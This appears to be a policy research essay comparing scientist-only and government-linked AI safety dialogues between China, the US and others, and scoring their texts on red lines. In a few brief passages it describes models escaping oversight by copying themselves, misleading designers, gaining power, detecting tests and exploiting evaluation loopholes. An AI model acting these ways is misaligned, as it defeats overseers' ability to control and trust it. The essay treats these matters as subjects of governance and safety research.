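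Guest and Williams describe three ways disclosure could damage national security. A rival could develop a response to a known strength, attack a known weakness, or act more boldly once it is less uncertain about what it faces. The effect on an AI race is less clear. In one formal model, more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In a later model, this is true only where a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning.

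They therefore suggest topics that participants can discuss without non-public technical details, such as lessons from national regulation, the design of international institutions, and red lines. They also suggest a few technical subjects that are unlikely to make models more powerful, such as detecting anomalous behaviour and preventing accidents when several AI systems interact.

Testing is harder to discuss safely. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a bioweapon, evaluators often use prompts or further training to bring out the ability, so describing a good test may teach a rival how to produce that ability. Guest and Williams therefore prefer to share tests for what they call evasive capabilities, which could help a model escape human oversight, such as the ability to copy itself to another server. A rival would gain less from a model that it could not control.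 But Guest and Williams acknowledge that research on such tests may also help people build more capable AI agents.

This advice makes it harder to work on the misuse of AI, a priority both in Kimmel's poll and at the IDAIS meeting in London. Scientists at a dialogue can agree that developers must test whether a model could help attackers, but they may have to leave the test methods to official talks with agreed rules on secrecy. The dialogue's text would then be less precise, whether or not officials attended.

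Guest and Williams say only one thing about officials, which is that many of their points should also apply to Track 1.5. An official's effect probably depends on which government she works for and what she knows. A foreign official who hears a careless remark can report it immediately, though a Chinese researcher with a duty to report would pass it to Beijing only slightly later. An official from a participant's own government may recognise that a subject is classified and stop the discussion. But she may also know secrets that the scientists don't, and her silence on a question could reveal information.

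Officials can sometimes make disclosure legitimate. Guest and Williams define disclosure as unintended only if it goes against the government's wishes, so a government could authorise an official to reveal something that reassures the other side. An official who attends in a purely private capacity has no such authority and cannot release information that belongs to a company. Since engineers hold most of the sensitive knowledge, keeping officials out does little to prevent proliferation.

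### A workshop with six hosts

In July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, six organisations held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The Chinese hosts were Concordia AI and two Tsinghua University institutes, the Center for International Security and Strategy and the Institute for AI International Governance. The Western hosts were the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford China Policy Lab. Participants came from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations, and met under the Chatham House Rule.

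*Special Edition* lists no government officials among the workshop's participants. If the list is complete, the workshop was Track 2, although some participants may have worked for organisations that answer to governments.

With three hosts on each side, neither side could easily present the workshop as its own event. Joint design also lets each group spot problems before the invitations go out. A Tsinghua institute can tell its partners which topic would need another ministry's opinion, and an American think tank can warn that a certain sponsor would cause trouble in Washington. But any of the six hosts can object, so an agenda may lose its most awkward item before any government sees it. How these six divided the work is not public.

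The subject was suitable for a meeting without officials, because people can discuss who should call whom after an AI accident, and what the caller should report, without explaining how to build a model. Agreeing on warning signs would be harder, because the best evidence may come from systems that companies have not released.

The conference also made officials easy to reach. Premier Li Qiang opened it, and Geoffrey Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology while he was there. The workshop's hosts could have briefed officials the same week without inviting them to the discussion, but no such briefing is known to have happened.

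The workshop may have helped Xiao Qian of CISS work out her May 2026 proposal for a way to communicate about AI incidents. But the only account of the workshop is one paragraph by one of its hosts, with no findings, names of participants or joint text. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what the group proposed with the channel that the two governments announced that September.

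## How the texts compare

Supporters of all-scientist dialogues expect them to produce bolder texts than meetings with officials do. Eight texts on AI allow a rough test. Groups largely from outside government drafted three of them: the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Shanghai and the October 2025 agreement on the digital economy. Governments hosted, commissioned or issued the other five:

- The two editions of the Singapore Consensus, from 2025 and 2026, list priorities for research on AI safety. Singapore organised the meetings that produced them.
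- The International AI Safety Report reviews the science for governments, which asked for it at the British summit in 2023. Its second edition came out in February 2026.
- The World AI Conference in Shanghai issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025.
- Biden and Xi agreed on the nuclear statement in Lima in November 2024.

### Five yes-or-no questions

A text can be bold in some ways and not in others. The table records whether the drafters named a specific AI behaviour or capability, wrote that it must never occur, said who must comply, gave a measurable test and proposed enforcement. A behaviour counts as specific if someone could look for it in a particular system. "Loss of control" alone doesn't count, because many different behaviours could lead to it. A proposal counts as enforcement if breaking the rule would have a consequence.

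| Text | Specific behaviour | Must never occur | Who is bound | Measurable test | Enforcement | Total yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Beijing (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| IDAIS-Shanghai (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Digital economy agreement (2025) | No | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Singapore Consensus (2025 and 2026, each) | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
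| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Nuclear statement (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |

Several of these scores are open to dispute, starting with the highest. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing signatories listed five things no AI system should do, including consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could do the other four. They put the burden of proof on developers and wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on an international audit of its rules. But some of the prohibitions are loose. A system may copy itself with "explicit human approval and assistance", and it may gain power if it doesn't do so "unduly".

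The Beijing signatories also asked governments to register models above "certain compute or capability thresholds" but gave no number, so their statement counts as having no measurable test. The one figure they gave, that a third of AI research budgets should go to safety, measures spending rather than danger.

The Shanghai signatories named deception and the undermining of safety controls, but it is debatable whether they prohibited either. According to the organisers' summary, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions AI must never take, which leaves others to decide what those actions are. They get a yes for enforcement because, by Caixin's account, models would have to pass safety evaluations before release, including some by third parties. Caixin also mentions a power-off function that works at any time. An inspector could check for one, but its presence would not show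 whether a model deceives people.

The digital economy delegates wrote that neither country should conduct cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres. This is a clear prohibition, but it covers the actions of states, and such an attack need not involve AI. Counting it anyway would raise the agreement's total from one to three.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has no "yes" in any column of the table. One of its 13 points is mainly about safety. The plan says "we need to" assess risks, build a testing system and "explore traceability management systems" against misuse. It calls on "all parties" without assigning tasks to anyone in particular. Its most definite request is for regular safety assessments of AI in public services, but it doesn't say who should carry them out.

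The nuclear statement has as many yes answers as the Shanghai text. The two presidents bound their own governments and made no exception to human control over nuclear decisions, but they included no way to check compliance.

The three texts by outsiders average 2.7 yes answers, and the five government-linked texts average 1.2. The difference comes entirely from IDAIS. The digital economy agreement, whose delegates also included no officials, scores slightly below the government-linked average.

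### Singapore's research agenda

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes itself as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". It followed a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. Four staff from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the Singapore agency whose assistant chief executive signed the IDAIS statement in Venice, served on the seven-member secretariat, and a fifth sat on the 14-member steering committee. Other contributors included people from an Indian ministry, the European Union's AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. All took part in an individual capacity, so the meeting was Track 1.5. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI.

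The organisers chose a subject on which rivals can agree. Bengio and colleagues argue that a shared research agenda benefits everyone and gives away little or no competitive advantage, at least where sensitive intellectual property is not involved. Governments also have little reason to object to research priorities, since a ministry can accept that scientists should study how models conceal their abilities without promising to ban any model.

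Government hosting seems to have widened the range of subjects. The 2025 edition, prepared by more than 100 experts from 11 countries, dealt only with technical research on general-purpose AI, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025). The 2026 edition adds society's resilience to AI failures as a fourth research area. It also has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents and a guide for policymakers that covers child safety, mental health and AI agents in business. Bengio and colleagues repeatedly describe doubts about safety as an obstacle to adopting AI, which is a natural concern for an agency that promotes the digital economy.

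The text says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" for developers. It doesn't specify any mechanism, so its score for enforcement is "no", but a regulator could quote the sentence in support of a new law.

All four IDAIS convenors, who had signed absolute prohibitions in Beijing, sat on the Singapore steering committee and signed a list of research problems there. Zhou Bowen, whose name is missing from the Shanghai statement, also joined the committee. This suggests that the kind of text strongly affects what the same scientists will endorse. Officials may not be the reason the Singapore text makes so few demands, because staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and other developers also contributed.

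### The Safety Report's ban on recommendations

The International AI Safety Report has a stricter limit, as it "does not make specific policy recommendations" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, which gave "technical feedback only", and the British government's AI Security Institute provided much of the secretariat. The writers jointly had full discretion over its content.

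Governments therefore decided what kind of text they wanted and left the findings to the scientists. Those findings are often uncomfortable for governments. The Safety Report states that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. It also states that most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary. A reader can easily conclude that governments should do more, although the report does not say so.

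The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio, who chairs the report, says the change followed extensive consultation and helps the report complement the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. It isn't clear how much of the change governments asked for. If they did ask for it, they moved the report closer to the dangers that most worry the IDAIS scientists.

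The 2024 interim edition illustrates the panel's limited power. Ireland's representative thought its general tone "excessively negative" and published a short dissent. If the rules had required every government's approval, the writers might have had to soften the text.

### Carnegie's case for two assessments

That episode comes from *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that no single body can produce an assessment that is fast, rigorous and acceptable to governments everywhere. Wide political participation takes time and adds subjects to argue about. Independent scientists can work faster, but governments may ignore findings they didn't help produce.

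Pouget and colleagues propose running two assessments side by side. The United Nations would lead a broad, political one, which scientists and policymakers would write together. It would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries representatives of 195 states must approve line by line. Pouget and colleagues value this process partly for the agreement and relationships it creates. They concede that it usually takes five to seven years, and that critics have accused the IPCC of making over-optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

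Independent academics would write the other assessment at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would not edit the answers. According to the paper, this independence matters most where the science is uncertain, such as in forecasts, because political interests can most easily influence a finding when nobody can prove it wrong.

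They also want the two assessments to be linked but independent. For instance, the United Nations could formally request the scientists' report each year, and the two bodies could share advisers. But if one body could not publish until the other had finished, a political dispute would delay both. The United Nations also should not rely on the scientists' report alone, because governments that had no say in it might reject it.

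The proposal is a reasoned but untested design, and some of its authors have a stake in the format. Robert Trager has signed IDAIS statements, and Kwan Yee Ng has worked on both the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Parts of the plan have since come about. The Safety Report has continued as a separate, narrower assessment alongside the United Nations panel, but Britain still helps to run it, whereas the authors had hoped for a permanent international host.

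A convenor could divide a dialogue in the same way, with scientists writing one text alone and a second group that includes officials writing another about what governments could do. The comparison has limits because red lines, unlike risk assessments, call for action. A government can accept that a model might help someone build a weapon and still refuse to ban the model.

### Other explanations for the gap

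Different mandates account for much of the gap between the two groups of texts. The Singapore Consensus and the Safety Report excluded policy by agreement, so their low scores reflect that agreement and are not evidence of hedging under pressure from an official. Without those three texts, the government side has only the nuclear statement and the Action Plan, which average 1.5.

Officials may weaken a text through the mandate itself, if governments will only sponsor scientists who promise not to make recommendations. But scientists have their own reasons to accept this limit. Pouget and colleagues favour it because an assessment that prescribes solutions may lose scientific credibility and get caught up in politics.

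Participants also select themselves. A computer scientist who considers catastrophic risk remote has little reason to spend three days at an IDAIS meeting, and one who attends but dislikes the statement can decline to sign it. The digital economy delegates came largely to discuss trade and technology, and they wrote a milder text on AI. Selection can't fully explain the differences, because the IDAIS convenors endorsed both the boldest text in the table and one of the more restrained ones.

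The subjects differ as well. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Overlap was strongest on concerns including transparency to users and the reliability of systems. Officials who need a text that both governments can accept may therefore focus on these everyday problems, where their own rules already overlap. Existing policy provides less support for a ban on AI that copies itself.

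That study has weaknesses. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before the United States withdrew a central one, President Biden's executive order on AI. They settled coding disagreements through discussion and did not calculate a formal measure of consistency. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS.

It is easier to make bold demands when someone else has to carry them out. The Beijing signatories could demand an international audit without having to find inspectors, pass a law or explain to a company why it must withdraw a product. Some of them ran AI companies that the rules would restrict, but even they were promising less than a government does when it accepts a prohibition.

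Officials can also use bold language when it commits them to little. MIRI quotes a Chinese official who told other countries to "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur" and that people can always press "the stop button at critical moments". The chair's statement from the 2026 conference in Shanghai (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026) calls for AI that "always remains under human control". This wording is as absolute as anything from IDAIS, but it doesn't identify a behaviour that would break the rule. It is also firmer than the Action Plan the same conference issued a year earlier, so officials' language can evidently become firmer within a year without scientists taking over the drafting.

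Governments have at times been more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the European Union agreed to work out the thresholds at which an AI model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. China did not join that statement. The signatories did not set any thresholds, but their commitment goes well beyond a general call for safety.

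The official texts suggest that officials will accept absolute language when it is vague, and specific language when it commits them only to further work. In the nuclear statement they accepted language that was both absolute and specific, probably because neither government wanted to give up human control anyway. They seem to avoid specific, absolute prohibitions that would require their governments to give something up. A handful of texts can't establish this narrower claim, but it fits the texts better than the usual claim that officials always hedge.

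None of the eight texts contains a measurable test, so the absence of officials made no difference on this point. The Beijing signatories wrote that scientists still had to develop methods for turning red lines into tests. Organisers may also keep test methods out of a public text for security reasons. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong urges scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require. Dong adds that it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics completely, and that deciding where to draw red lines is one of the difficulties.

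No text exists in two versions, one drafted with officials and one without. The closest pair is the Brookings–Tsinghua teams' common ground of April 2024 and the presidents' later statement, which covers only the nuclear part of that common ground. There is no evidence that the presidents' staff worked from the experts' version, although it looks as if officials cut it down. A convenor could produce better evidence with little effort by asking officials to mark up a finished statement and keeping both copies.

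### The dialogues side by side

The next table compares the dialogues on candour, transfer and vetting. "(P)" marks a claim by a participant, an organiser or a government that took part.

| Dialogue | Serving officials | Candour | Transfer | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Mostly after drafting, at some meetings (P) | Little known | Governments used the statements (P) | Chinese authorities knew of the meetings there; no known edits |
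| Brookings–Tsinghua | Invited as observers (P) | War games with mixed teams helped people leave set positions (P) | Track 2 made the nuclear statement possible (P) | Little known |
| Digital economy | None listed (P) | "Frank" (P); delegates criticised both governments in print | Agencies receive the text; no known decision | None known |
| China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue | Chinese, probably no Americans | "Candid" (P) | None known | A party department co-convenes it and issues summaries |
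| Singapore exchange, 2026 | From several governments | Little known | None known | Singapore's government organised it and staffed the secretariat |
| Pugwash, early years | A few | Soviet delegates had written directives | A proposal won Soviet approval in about ten weeks; contacts helped the test ban (P) | Soviet party leaders approved delegates |
| US–China nuclear dialogue | From both countries | Talking points gave way to open disagreement (P) | American officials received reports; no known policy change (P) | Both governments influenced the agenda (P) |
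| Official US–China AI talks | Delegates on both sides | "Candid" in September 2026 (P) | The presidents later agreed on an incident channel | Governments choose the delegates and topics |

Nearly everything known about candour in these dialogues comes from people who attended them. The exception is Pugwash, where the Soviet archives show that delegates followed instructions even though few officials attended. The best account of participants becoming franker comes from the nuclear dialogue, which included officials from both countries. Neither case supports the view that excluding officials is enough to make people speak freely.

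The nuclear dialogue is not known for any joint statement. IDAIS published the boldest text but no detailed account of its discussions. Outsiders therefore can't test whether franker meetings produce stronger texts.

Participants' claims about transfer differ in whether the speaker saw it happen. Wiesner could describe firsthand what he had told the president, while Ya-Qin Zhang, who said that governments had used IDAIS statements, was describing what other people had done with a text. The strongest case in the table doesn't depend on a participant's word, because Soviet records trace Szilárd's proposal from the conference to the party leadership, and the man who took it to Khrushchev held no ministry post.

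Vetting is the hardest to detect from outside, and timing can suggest it without proving it. Caixin reports that Hinton signed the Shanghai statement on 25 July 2025, the day after he met the city's party secretary, though the text may already have been final. According to *Special Edition*, the official accounts of that meeting mention safety only in general terms and don't specify which risks they discussed. Dated drafts would show whether the text changed between the meeting and the signing.
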